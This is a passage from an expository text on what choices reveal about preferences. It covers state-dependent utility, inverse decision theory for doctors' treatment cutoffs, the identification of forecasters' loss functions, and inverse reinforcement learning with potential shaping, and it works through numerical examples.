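and $K = 8c - 50$. A man who would pay up to £50,000 has a $K$ of 350, and one who would pay up to £10,000 has a $K$ of 30. At a $K$ of −50 he would pay nothing, since having £100,000 would then be worth 50 to him whether she lived or died.

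People fairly often make choices that change the odds of different states. Karni and Schmeidler mention a traveller who cancels a flight in bad weather and goes by land, which changes how long they are likely to live. Workers also change their odds when they accept or refuse dangerous jobs. Viscusi and Evans, in *Utility Functions That Depend on Health Status*, estimate that injuries at work reduce both people's utility and how much they value an extra dollar. Insurance choices at fixed odds could reveal only the second effect, because they depend on the scale of utility in each state and not on its level.

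Such choices can reveal more of the constants when the agent has more independent ways of changing the odds. If an action $a$ gives the states credences $p_a(s)$, the constants contribute $\sum_s p_a(s)\,d(s)$ to its expected utility, and they stay hidden only if this sum is the same for every available action. The economist Jacques Drèze illustrates a case where choices reveal only some of the constants. A sailor about to cross the Atlantic may meet no storm, a storm that does minor damage, or a storm that breaks the mast. He can take on a volunteer crew, which makes a broken mast less likely but doesn't affect the weather. Whether he takes the crew can show how much worse he thinks a broken mast is than minor damage, but not how much he wishes for good weather.

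Fixing all the constants relative to one another requires as many linearly independent sets of credences as there are states. In one of Baccelli's examples, there are three states and the agent can bring about the credences (1/6, 1/3, 1/2), (1/8, 1/2, 3/8) or (1/12, 2/3, 1/4). These three sets are not linearly independent. The third lies on the straight line through the other two, so comparing it with them gives no further information about the constants. Adding 4 to the utility of the first state and 1 to that of the second raises the expected utility of all three options by 1, so the agent's choices stay the same. If the agent could instead bring about (1/6, 1/3, 1/2), (5/8, 1/8, 1/4) and (3/10, 1/10, 3/5), its choices would stay the same only if the same amount were added to every constant.

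An agent might value an action for its own sake, which complicates any inference of this kind. If the sailor enjoys company, for example, taking on a crew is poor evidence of what he thinks about masts. Observing him under different weather forecasts would help, because company should be worth about the same whatever the forecast, while protection is worth more when a storm is more likely.

The observer also has to know the agent's credences given each act, not just a single set of credences. *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) describes a manager who bets on whether one of her employees will be promoted. If she wins $100 when the employee is promoted, she has a reason to promote them, and if she wins it when they aren't, she has a reason not to. An observer who knew only that she thought promotion 50 percent likely before hearing about the bet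 would misread both decisions.

If a person maximizes expected utility, their choices at fixed odds don't reveal the constants, because expected utility adds the states together. Mononen shows that choices made by a different rule can reveal them. An extremely cautious person might ignore the odds and judge each insurance policy by whichever state is worse for them, healthy or injured. Such a person buys cover until the two states are equally good. So even though they can't influence whether they get injured, buying full cover reveals that being injured with the payout is exactly as good for them as being healthy without it.

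### Imagined credences

Economists who don't know an agent's credences have looked for other ways to separate the credences from the utilities. In *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983) ask the agent to choose twice, once with its actual credences and once as if it had different credences that the experimenter specifies. They add a consistency axiom, which roughly requires the agent's tastes within each state to be the same both times.

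Mr Smith's actual bets give money half as much weight if his wife dies as if she lives. We ask him to imagine that a colleague has convinced him that her chance of survival is 0.8, and to bet again. His new bets give money one eighth as much weight if she dies as if she lives. Dividing this ratio by the odds of death we specified, $0.2/0.8 = \tfrac14$, shows that money is worth half as much to him if she dies. That difference in value fully explains the ratio of one half in his original bets, so his actual credence that she will survive must be 0.5.

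The calculation assumes that he bets as someone with a credence of 0.8 would. If he managed to imagine only a credence of 0.75, we would wrongly infer an actual credence of about 0.57. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) makes the related criticism that the system depends on an arbitrary choice of imagined credences and so doesn't guarantee a unique answer.

An observer who already knows Mr Smith's credences doesn't need this method, though it could help check the assumptions. The method wouldn't reveal $K$ either, since each set of bets is made at fixed odds. Karni and Schmeidler's earlier paper requires more of the agent, who must compare complete packages of states and prizes at different odds. For example, he might compare a 50 percent chance that his wife lives with a 60 percent chance, with his wealth specified in each case. These comparisons fix the whole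 utility function up to one scale and one constant.

Baccelli objects in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* that nobody makes such a choice, because people act on the credences they have and don't choose between one set and another. Karni and Schmeidler point to the traveller who cancels a flight. That seems a good answer where the agent can influence the state, but in those cases the observer could watch what the agent does and wouldn't need to ask about imagined odds. Where the agent can't influence it, the method relies on the agent's reported preferences, and no later choice would show whether the report was accurate.

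### Which changes are invisible?

All of these cases have the same structure, which is easiest to see if we stop separating states from prizes. List every outcome the agent might care about, such as "she dies and he has £50,000". Once we know the agent's credences, each act is a list of known probabilities, one for each outcome. Write $a$ and $b$ for the lists of two acts and $u$ for the list of utilities. The formula for expected utility then shortens to $a \cdot u$ for the first act. If the agent chooses the first act when the second was available, then

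$$(a - b)\cdot u \ge 0.$$

Each choice is therefore a linear inequality on the utilities, with coefficients that the observer knows.

Suppose that there are three outcomes and two acts, with probabilities

$$a = (0.8,\ 0,\ 0.2) \quad\text{and}\quad b = (0.4,\ 0,\ 0.6).$$

The difference $a - b$ is $(0.4, 0, -0.4)$. If an agent chooses the first act, then $0.4u_1 - 0.4u_3 \ge 0$, so the first outcome is at least as good for them as the third. The second outcome's utility doesn't affect the choice because its coefficient is zero.

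The choice doesn't constrain the utility of the second outcome, because both acts give that outcome the same probability. This holds even when the probability isn't zero. If the acts give the three outcomes probabilities of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), the second outcome has probability 0.3 whichever act the agent chooses, so its utility could still take any value.

In general, adding a list of numbers $h$ to the utilities is invisible if

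$$h \cdot (a - b) = 0$$

for every pair of acts that the agent could choose between. In geometrical terms, $h$ is orthogonal to all the differences between available acts. Adding the same number to every utility always passes this test, because the probabilities in each act sum to one. If there are $n$ outcomes and the differences between acts span $r$ dimensions, the invisible changes form a space of $n - r$ dimensions. In the first example $n$ is 3 and $r$ is 1, so there are two independent invisible changes, one to the second utility alone and one to all three together.

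Mr Smith's $K$ is an invisible change of this kind. Suppose he could end up with one of three sums of money, so that there are six outcomes, three in which his wife lives and three in which she dies. Every bet gives the first three a total probability of 0.5. The differences in probability between any two bets therefore sum to zero over those three outcomes, and adding $K$ to their utilities doesn't change which bet he prefers. The differences between bets span four of the six dimensions, which leaves two independent invisible changes. One adds a constant to the utilities of the outcomes in which she lives, and the other adds a constant to those in which she dies. Paying for a better surgeon changes the probability that she lives, which adds a fifth dimension. The only invisible change left is adding the same constant to all six utilities.

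The same is true of the umbrella walker's motives. An outcome in which the laptop is ruined and the coat stays dry has zero probability under both acts, so the walker's choice doesn't constrain its utility unless the walk is changed to make that outcome possible. Potential shaping is another example, for decisions that unfold over time. It adds rewards that cancel along every path except for a constant fixed by the starting state.

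### Exact and noisy choosers

A change to the agent's utility function is invisible if no choice among the available acts could reveal it. Other changes also go undetected if the agent always picks the best act, because a single choice shows which act is better but not by how much.

Add a third act to the first example, $c = (0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0)$. The differences now span two dimensions, so the only invisible change is a common constant. Suppose that the agent chooses $a$ from all three. This gives two inequalities:

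$$u_1 \ge u_3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad u_2 \le 0.6u_1 + 0.4u_3$$

If we set $u_1$ to 1 and $u_3$ to 0, $u_2$ can be any number up to 0.6, so the second outcome could be better than the third or far worse.

The utilities that satisfy such inequalities form a *cone*, meaning that any positive multiple of a solution is also a solution, and so is the sum of any two solutions. The cone always contains the constant utility function. More choices narrow the cone by adding inequalities, and finding a point of indifference narrows it faster by replacing an inequality with an equation.

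An agent who makes mistakes can reveal more. Under a common model called softmax, the agent chooses better acts more often, and the odds of choosing one act over another depend on the difference in their expected utilities:

$$\frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = \exp\!\left(\frac{(a-b)\cdot u}{\tau}\right)$$

The number $\tau$ is called the temperature, and a higher temperature means more random choices. If the observer knows $\tau$, they can take logarithms and calculate the difference exactly:

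$$(a-b)\cdot u = \tau \log\frac{P(a)}{P(b)}$$

Suppose the temperature is 0.2 and the agent, offered $a$ and $b$ many times, chooses $a$ 73.1 percent of the time. The odds are then about 2.72 to 1, and their logarithm is 1, so the expected utility of $a$ is 0.2 higher than that of $b$, and $u_1 - u_3$ is 0.5. If the agent chooses $a$ and $c$ equally often, the two acts have equal expected utilities, and $u_2$ must be 0.3 above $u_3$. The utilities are then known except for a constant added to all of them. Indifference no longer fits the data, because an indifferent agent would choose $a$ over $b$ only half the time.

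These figures assume that the observer knows the frequencies exactly. After 100 choices between $a$ and $b$, the estimate of $u_1 - u_3$ would have a standard error of about 0.11. If the observer doesn't know the temperature, they again can't determine the unit of utility, since doubling both the utilities and the temperature leaves every frequency the same. Doubling also leaves the ratios of utility differences the same, so the observer would still know that the second outcome's utility lies 60 percent of the way from the third's to the first's. But if the agent only ever chose between $a$ and $b$, the observer would learn nothing from the noise about the second outcome's utility, however long they watched.

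## How much is revealed by the same decision made at many different credences?

Observers often see an agent face the same few options at different credences, but they can rarely offer it new acts. For example, an emergency room doctor decides for one patient after another whether to treat for a heart attack. The doctor's credence that the patient is having one might be 2 percent in one case and 90 percent in the next.

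Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, work out how much a series of such decisions reveals. They call the problem inverse decision theory, following Davies and Swartz and colleagues, who first applied it to doctors choosing treatments based on a few test results. This literature uses *loss functions*, utility functions with the sign reversed, so the agent picks the act with the lowest expected loss.

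### Four costs and one cutoff

Each decision about a patient can end in four ways. Write $C_{10}$ for the cost of treating a patient who isn't having a heart attack and $C_{01}$ for the cost of missing one. $C_{00}$ and $C_{11}$ are the costs of the two correct decisions, leaving a healthy patient alone and treating a sick one. If the doctor's credence in a heart attack is $q$, treating has an expected loss of $(1-q)C_{10} + qC_{11}$, and not treating has an expected loss of $(1-q)C_{00} + qC_{01}$. Suppose that a wrong decision always costs more than the right one. Treating is then at least as good whenever $q \ge c$, where

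$$c = \frac{C_{10} - C_{00}}{C_{10} + C_{01} - C_{00} - C_{11}}.$$

Laidlaw and Russell prove that the four costs affect the doctor's decisions only through this number. Any set of costs is equivalent to one in which correct decisions cost nothing, an unnecessary treatment costs $c$ and a missed heart attack costs $1-c$.

For example, costs $(C_{00}, C_{01}, C_{10}, C_{11})$ of (0, 4, 1, 0) give a cutoff of 1/5, or 0.2. Costs of (2, 13, 5, 1) give 3/15, which is also 0.2. The second list is the first multiplied by 3, with 2 then added to both costs for a healthy patient and 1 to both costs for a sick one. The state constants 2 and 1 stay hidden, like Mr Smith's $K$. The decisions do show that the doctor finds a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, each compared with the right decision for that patient.

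### How many decisions does it take?

The cutoff must lie above every credence at which the doctor held back and no higher than any credence at which they treated. An estimate that fits all the decisions can therefore be wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ only if no patient happened to fall within $\varepsilon$ of the cutoff on one side or the other. Suppose that the share of patients in each of these two bands is at least $p_c\,\varepsilon$, so that $p_c$ measures how often the doctor's credences come near the cutoff. Laidlaw and Russell show that the error is at most $\varepsilon$, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, once the number of decisions $m$ satisfies

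$$m \ge \frac{\log(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\varepsilon}.$$

If the credences are spread evenly between 0 and 1, $p_c$ is 1, and 369 decisions are enough to locate the cutoff to within 0.01 with 95 percent confidence. If borderline patients are a tenth as common, it takes 3,689 decisions. No method can improve on these numbers by more than a constant factor. Ten times the precision takes ten times as many decisions, whereas averaging noisy measurements would take a hundred times as many. This rate holds only if the doctor never mistakes which side of the cutoff a patient is on.

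When every case is clear, $p_c$ is zero near the cutoff and an observer learns nothing about $c$ from the decisions. Nobody would quarantine a traveller who has tested negative on a perfectly accurate test. Two officials might disagree strongly about travellers who have some symptoms and no test result, but they will make identical decisions if they only see travellers who have taken a perfect test. Certainty helped with the shopper's baskets because it let the observer ignore beliefs, but here it means the observer can infer only that the agent prefers right answers to wrong ones.

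A real doctor might be in a hurry and look only at blood pressure and heart rate. Laidlaw and Russell show that this does little harm if the observer knows which data the doctor uses, because the doctor still applies the cutoff $c$ to the probability of a heart attack given those data. An observer who doesn't know must also work out which data those are. The number of decisions required then grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, and the result needs an extra assumption about how the possible ways of deciding relate to one another. If the observer knows only that the doctor's decisions are nearly as good as the best ones, even an unlimited number of decisions won't determine $c$.

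The same method can test for discrimination. An emergency room might treat a smaller share of its uninsured patients because fewer of them are seriously ill, or because doctors demand stronger evidence before treating them. Estimating separate cutoffs for insured and uninsured patients distinguishes these explanations, while a lower treatment rate is consistent with both.

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, estimated cutoffs for language models that advise patients. They asked each model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. From 1,248 case descriptions, they calculated how many times worse a missed emergency was than an unnecessary referral, judging by each model's recommendations. A ratio of 10 corresponds to a cutoff of 1/11, or about 0.09. The ratios varied widely between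 models and changed with the amount of reasoning a model did before answering. These estimates are reliable only if the stated probabilities are. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) uses a similar procedure and reports that other ways of asking for the probabilities didn't change the results significantly.

### Forecasts with more than two answers

Many decisions, such as how much stock to order, amount to predicting a quantity. Lieli and Stinchcombe (2012), in *On the Recoverability of Forecasters’ Preferences*, suppose that an observer sees a long series of forecasts and knows the forecaster's credences over all possible values each time. The loss from forecasting $\hat y$ when the true value is $y$ is $\ell(\hat y, y)$, which they assume is continuous. They also assume that a forecaster who is certain of the value strictly prefers to report it.

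They compare loss functions in two ways. Two loss functions are *affine equivalent* if

$$\ell'(\hat y, y) = r\,\ell(\hat y, y) + g(y), \qquad r > 0,$$

which allows a change of units and a different constant for each true value. They are *forecast equivalent* if they lead to the same best forecasts at every possible set of credences. Affine equivalence implies forecast equivalence, because each $g(y)$ is a state constant.

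Conversely, if there are only two possible values, any two loss functions with the same cutoff are affine equivalent, as the doctor's two lists of costs were. A long series of yes-or-no decisions can therefore reveal the whole loss function, apart from the units and the state constants, if the agent's credences come arbitrarily close to the cutoff from both sides. With three or more possible values, two loss functions can produce the same forecasts forever without being affine equivalent.

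A baker must decide how many loaves to bake before knowing the demand. Each loaf too few costs 75p in lost profit, and each unsold loaf costs 25p. Baking one more loaf is worthwhile as long as the baker's credence that the current number is enough to meet demand is below 0.75. The baker stops when that credence reaches 0.75, at what statisticians call the 0.75-quantile.

Another baker makes the first hundred loaves with expensive flour, so each of those costs £7.50 if it is missing and £2.50 if nobody buys it. From the hundred-and-first loaf on, the costs are 75p and 25p again. Both costs are ten times as large for an early loaf, so the credence at which it stops being worth baking is the same. If the two bakers have the same beliefs about demand, they will therefore bake the same number of loaves, whatever those beliefs are. But for the second baker, baking 50 loaves when customers want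 100 is ten times as bad as baking 150 when they want 200, while for the first baker the two errors are equally bad.

In Lieli and Stinchcombe's general version, $\varphi$ is any continuous, strictly increasing function, and the loss is

$$\ell_\varphi(\hat y, y) = \begin{cases} \alpha\,[\varphi(y) - \varphi(\hat y)] & \text{if } \hat y < y,\\ (1-\alpha)\,[\varphi(\hat y) - \varphi(y)] & \text{if } \hat y \ge y. \end{cases}$$

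The best forecast is the $\alpha$-quantile for every choice of $\varphi$. Forecasts can reveal $\alpha$, but they reveal nothing about $\varphi$.

### Two managers who always agree

Lieli and Stinchcombe also give an example with only three possible values, which makes it possible to check everything by hand. Suppose that two hospital managers, Asha and Ben, must decide each day whether to staff the hospital for a quiet, normal or busy night. Their losses are

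$$\ell_{\text{Asha}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 3\\ 1 & 0 & 2\\ 3 & 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \ell_{\text{Ben}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 & 4\\ 3 & 0 & 1\\ 4 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rows are the staffing plans and the columns are the nights that follow, both in the order quiet, normal, busy. If the hospital has staffed for a normal night, Asha finds a busy night twice as bad as a quiet one, and Ben finds a busy night a third as bad as a quiet one.

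Suppose both managers have credences (1/2, 0, 1/2). Asha's expected losses from the three plans are $\tfrac12 \cdot 3$, $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 2$ and $\tfrac12 \cdot 3$, which all equal 1.5. Ben's are $\tfrac12 \cdot 4$, $\tfrac12 \cdot 3 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1$ and $\tfrac12 \cdot 4$, which all equal 2. Both managers are therefore indifferent among the three plans.

At other credences $(p_1, p_2, p_3)$, Asha prefers quiet staffing to normal staffing if $p_2 + 3p_3 < p_1 + 2p_3$. Since the credences sum to one, this simplifies to $p_1 > \tfrac12$. Ben has the same preference if $3p_2 + 4p_3 < 3p_1 + p_3$, which also simplifies to $p_1 > \tfrac12$. Both prefer busy staffing to normal staffing exactly when $p_3 > \tfrac12$. They will therefore choose the same plan every night as long as they share credences.

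The managers' case is a smaller version of the bakers' case. Asha's losses are the distances between the three kinds of night when we place them at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, and Ben's are the distances when we place them at 0, 3 and 4. Each manager minimises the expected distance by choosing the median night, which doesn't depend on the spacing.

Counting equations also explains this. Each manager has six costs for wrong plans, but the units are arbitrary, so only five ratios need to be determined. Each point of indifference gives an equation. Indifference between quiet and normal staffing gives two independent equations, as does indifference between normal and busy staffing. The only relevant tie between quiet and busy staffing is at (1/2, 0, 1/2), and its equation follows from the other four. One ratio therefore stays free, and any weighted average of the two matrices also leads to the same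 plans.

Changing their options would reveal the difference between Asha and Ben. Suppose both are certain that the night will be normal, but a payroll fault prevents them from staffing for one, so they must staff for a quiet or a busy night. Asha would staff for a quiet night, at a loss of 1 rather than 2, and Ben would staff for a busy one, at a loss of 1 rather than 3. They might also pay different amounts to learn in advance what the night would be like.

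### How common is this problem?

The main theorem in Lieli and Stinchcombe's paper shows that examples like these are exceptional. They arise from an indifference between three forecasts at credences that rule out one of the three values, like the managers' indifference at (1/2, 0, 1/2). The theorem excludes the loss functions for which such ties are too widespread to avoid. Among all other continuous loss functions, forecast equivalence implies affine equivalence. The excluded functions form a very small part of the whole in two technical senses, one of which extends the idea of zero volume to spaces with infinitely many dimensions. When there are three possible values, a loss function is a point in a six-dimensional space, and the exceptions lie on five-dimensional surfaces. Almost any small change to Asha's costs would move her loss function off the surface it lies on.

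Lieli, Stinchcombe and Grolmusz (2019), in *Unrestricted and controlled identification of loss functions*, provide a simple test for such ties. If the middle one of three values has zero credence, there is a three-way tie exactly when

$$\ell(1,3)\,\ell(3,1) - \ell(1,3)\,\ell(2,1) - \ell(2,3)\,\ell(3,1) = 0.$$

Asha's costs give $9 - 3 - 6 = 0$ and Ben's give $16 - 12 - 4 = 0$. With squared-error loss and three equally spaced values, the result would be $16 - 4 - 4 = 8$. Similar tests cover ties where one of the other two values has zero credence.

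The theorem doesn't show that an observer will rarely meet an exception in practice, because people's loss functions aren't drawn at random. They often have a simple structure for good reasons. Anyone who loses a fixed sum for every unit of error, like the first baker, has one of the exceptional loss functions. Absolute error is also a standard measure of forecast accuracy.

### How much must the credences vary?

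Identifying every non-exceptional loss function requires a very wide variety of observations. Lieli and Stinchcombe's theorem assumes that the forecaster's credences eventually come arbitrarily close to every possible distribution, in combination with every possible set of values. They show that much of this variety is necessary. For example, an observer can't learn how bad a forecast is unless the forecaster sometimes makes it, and guaranteeing that every forecast is made requires credences that come close to certainty in each value.

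The set of options has to vary too. The forecasters in this theory may only name values that they consider possible, so an option disappears whenever its credence falls to zero. To see why this helps, take two more managers with losses of

$$\ell_{\text{Carla}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 3\\ 1 & 0 & 1\\ 3 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \ell_{\text{Dev}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 4\\ 1 & 0 & 2\\ 5 & 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

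When all three plans are available, Carla and Dev both staff for a quiet night if $p_1 > p_2 + 2p_3$, for a busy night if $p_3 > p_2 + 2p_1$, and for a normal night otherwise. Whenever they would find quiet and busy staffing equally good, they choose normal staffing instead, so the observer never sees them choose directly between quiet and busy staffing.

Now suppose a festival is planned in town. The night will be busy if the festival goes ahead and quiet if the organisers cancel it, and the managers must staff for one or the other. Carla now switches to busy staffing at a credence of 1/2 in a busy night, and Dev switches at 5/9. If both have a credence of 0.53, Carla staffs for a busy night and Dev for a quiet one. Asha and Ben would both switch at 1/2, so their choices here wouldn't distinguish them.

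These requirements apply to an observer who assumes almost nothing about the shape of the loss function. If the observer assumes a formula with $d$ unknown parameters, forecasts at $d$ linearly independent sets of credences will usually determine those parameters, at least locally, but the formula may be wrong.

### When fewer options reveal more

Squared error is the most common loss function in forecasting, and it makes the mean the best forecast. But it isn't the only one that does. The same is true of every *Bregman loss*, which has the form

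$$\ell(\hat y, y) = \varphi(y) - \varphi(\hat y) - \varphi'(\hat y)\,(y - \hat y)$$

for some strictly convex function $\varphi$. Squared error is the case $\varphi(y) = y^2$. The derivative of the expected loss with respect to the forecast is $\varphi''(\hat y)(\hat y - E[Y])$, which is zero only at the mean, whatever $\varphi$ is. As with the bakers, the factor $\varphi''$ changes how much is at stake at each level of the forecast but not where the forecaster should stop.

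Lieli and colleagues show that limiting the forecaster's options can separate these loss functions. Suppose that a weather forecaster is predicting rain, which we code as 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. If they can report any number between 0 and 1, every Bregman loss leads them to report their credence in rain, and the observer learns nothing about which loss they have. If they must say either "rain" or "no rain", the loss function matters again. For one family of Bregman losses, with a parameter $a$, the forecaster says "rain" above a credence of

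$$c_a = \frac{1}{1 - e^{-a}} - \frac{1}{a}.$$

This threshold is 0.58 when $a$ is 1 and 0.81 when $a$ is 5, so two forecasters with these values would choose differently at a credence of 0.7. Financial analysts are in a similar position when they recommend that clients buy, hold or sell a stock without forecasting its price.

The restriction doesn't help with the bakers' kind of loss function, which Lieli and colleagues call generalised piecewise linear. A quantile can always be found among the values the forecaster considers possible, so excluding impossible values leaves the same forecasts available, and $\varphi$ remains unidentified.

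### When the observer knows the credences only on average

A doctor notices things about a patient that aren't in the records. An observer reading the records might know only that 10 percent of patients with atypical symptoms are having a heart attack. If the doctor's credences are accurate, they average 0.1 for these patients, but the observer doesn't know the doctor's credence for any single patient.

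Lieli and Stinchcombe show that the average still limits the cutoff. Let $p$ be the average credence in a group of patients and $Q$ the share that the doctor treats. Every treated patient has a credence of at least $c$, so the treated patients alone contribute at least $cQ$ to the average, and $c$ can't exceed $p/Q$. The treated patients also contribute at most $Q$, and the untreated ones at most $c(1-Q)$, which gives a lower limit. Together,

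$$\frac{p - Q}{1 - Q} \;\le\; c \;\le\; \frac{p}{Q}.$$

Suppose the doctor treats 40 percent of the patients with atypical symptoms. The cutoff is then at most 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. Suppose also that 80 percent of patients with classic symptoms are having a heart attack, and that the doctor treats 76 percent of all patients with classic symptoms. The cutoff must then be at least 0.04/0.24, or about 0.17. Without knowing the credence for any patient, the observer can conclude that this doctor considers a missed heart attack between three and five times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

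How much a group reveals depends on the gap between $p$ and $Q$. If the share of a group that the doctor treats equals the share having a heart attack, the limits are 0 and 1, so the group reveals nothing.

### What do economic forecasters want?

Economists have used these ideas to study professional forecasters, whose predictions are often biased. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, examined forecasts of growth in nominal US output by 108 participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Ninety of them underpredicted growth on average. A rational forecaster who minimises squared error should have errors that average zero, and close to 30 percent of the participants failed a test of this at the 5 percent significance level. When they allowed forecasters to weigh overprediction and underprediction differently, the failure rate dropped to about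 5 percent, which is the rate expected by chance if every forecaster were rational.

The asymmetry didn't have to be large. Most estimates implied that forecasters weighted overprediction between one and about 2.3 times as heavily as underprediction. In a separate, very small sample, six academic forecasters were closer to symmetry than forecasters from industry and banking, perhaps because fewer people lose money when an academic is too optimistic.

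Elliott and colleagues couldn't observe anyone's credences, and warn that their tests have little power with so few forecasts from each person. They also show that the standard test can't distinguish a forecaster who uses information badly from one who uses it well but has an asymmetric loss function. An observer who knew the forecaster's credences could settle this by checking whether the forecast was below the mean of those credences.

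It wouldn't settle every question about the loss function. The same three economists had developed their method in *Estimation and testing of forecast rationality under flexible loss* (2005) and applied it there to IMF and OECD forecasts of government budget deficits. For some countries, they concluded that the loss from underpredicting the deficit was up to three times the loss from overpredicting it. Lieli and colleagues object that this conclusion depends on assuming that the loss is proportional to the size of the error. They re-estimated the IMF's loss function for France with a family of piecewise-linear losses in which $\varphi(y)$ is $y^b$ for positive deficits. The estimates of $\alpha$ ranged from 0.46 when $b$ was 0.25 to 0.33 when $b$ was 3, and none differed significantly from one half.

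An $\alpha$ of one half implies a symmetric loss function only if $b$ is 1. Suppose the deficit is 1. If $b$ is 2, a forecast of 2 is three times as bad as a forecast of 0. If $b$ is one half, the forecast of 2 is less than half as bad as the forecast of 0. Observing the IMF's credences wouldn't help to choose between these values of $b$, since all of them make the median the best forecast. *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive* (2015) therefore recommends that researchers estimate only which summary of the credences the forecaster reports, such as a particular quantile, and stop trying to recover the shape of the loss function.

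## Why do many reward functions produce the same behaviour over time?

What someone does now often changes the options they will have later, though this isn't true of the doctor, whose decision about one patient doesn't affect who comes in next, or the baker, who starts afresh each morning. A person who goes to an evening class might enjoy it, or might find it dull but want the job that the certificate leads to. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, call separating immediate rewards from future ones the fundamental challenge of the field. Knowing the person's beliefs doesn't solve this, because both kinds of student can hold the same belief about how likely the class is to get them the job.

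### Markov decision processes

The usual model of such behaviour is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state $s$ and takes an action $a$. The next state is $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$, and the agent gains a reward $R(s,a,s')$. The utility of the whole course of events is the sum

$$R(s_0,a_0,s_1) + \gamma R(s_1,a_1,s_2) + \gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2,s_3) + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and the value $V(s)$ of a state is the total the agent can expect from there on.

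In this model, knowing an agent's beliefs means knowing the transition probabilities it expects. The results below also assume that the observer knows the agent's discount factor, which isn't a belief.

Researchers can also infer unknown beliefs from known wants. Rawat and Rust describe work by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that professional tennis players want to win each game. They could then infer from the direction of each serve how the players thought that direction would affect their chances of winning.

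Suppose a worker has either a junior post (state 1) or a senior post (state 2). Each year she can stay where she is or move to the other post, and her employer always agrees. Her reward is 1 for a year of staying in the junior post, 2 for a year of staying in the senior post, and 0 for a year in which she moves. Her discount factor is 0.9.

Staying in the senior post for ever is worth $2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + \dots = 20$. If she starts in the junior post, staying there for ever is worth 10, while moving up and then staying in the senior post is worth $0 + 0.9 \times 20 = 18$. So she moves up in the first year and stays in the senior post.

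### Which reward functions make a policy optimal?

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell formally posed the inverse problem of finding which rewards would make an agent's policy optimal. They considered an agent that always takes the same action in a given state. In their simplest case, the reward depends only on the state, so we can write it as a list $r$ with one number per state.

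Let $P_\pi$ be the table of transition probabilities when the agent follows its policy, and $P_a$ the table when it takes action $a$ everywhere. The values under the policy satisfy $V = r + \gamma P_\pi V$, which gives $V = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} r$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every action $a$ and in every state,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} r \ge 0.$$

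In words, the agent's chosen action must lead to next states at least as valuable, on average, as those from any other action. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) derives this condition from Bellman's equation, which implies that a policy is optimal if departing from it once would never help. *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the inequalities are strict exactly when the policy is the only optimal one.

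Suppose that the worker's reward depends only on the post she holds at the start of the year, and is $r_1$ for the junior post and $r_2$ for the senior one. Given what she does, the senior post has a value of $10r_2$ and the junior post a value of $r_1 + 9r_2$. The condition then reduces to $r_2 \ge r_1$, so any two rewards are consistent with her behaviour as long as the senior post's is at least as high as the junior post's.

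The two rewards could also be equal. A reward of zero everywhere fits any policy, just as a constant utility function fitted every umbrella habit. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) calls this solution degenerate. Cao and colleagues point out that if the reward can depend on the action, we could also fit any agent by giving it a positive reward for whatever it does in each state and zero for anything else. The agent would then behave as observed simply because it likes behaving that way.

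Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by the widest margin. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, this gives −1 for the junior post and 1 for the senior one. Those rewards describe a worker who dislikes one post as much as she likes the other. Her behaviour fits rewards of 0 and 1 just as well, so the rule chooses between the two by adding an assumption to the data. According to Rawat and Rust, Ramachandran and Amir later showed that the rule picks the most probable reward function for an observer who starts out expecting most rewards to be close to zero.

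When the reward depends on both the state and the action, we can write down every solution explicitly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) and *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) both use a formula equivalent to

$$r(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s') - \zeta(s,a).$$

Here $V$ can be any list of values. The penalty $\zeta(s,a)$ is zero for the actions that the agent takes, and for the others it can be any number that isn't negative. It measures how much the agent would lose by taking the action once and then returning to its policy. The worker's actual rewards correspond to values of 18 and 20, with a penalty of 0.8 for staying in the junior post and 3.8 for leaving the senior one. (If she stayed junior for one year and moved up the next, she would get $1 + 0.9 \times 18 = 17.2$, which is 0.8 less than 18.)

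This example has four rewards, and the formula lets us choose two values and two penalties. Her behaviour therefore rules out only the combinations of rewards that would make a penalty negative. It doesn't fix any of the rewards, even relative to the others.

### Potential shaping

Even an observer who knew the penalties would not know the values. This ambiguity is the best known in the field. Ng, Harada and Russell described it in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), where they set out to find which changes to a reward function are safe when training a machine.

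Give each state any number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and change the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. To see that this never changes a choice, add up the extra terms along a path of $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

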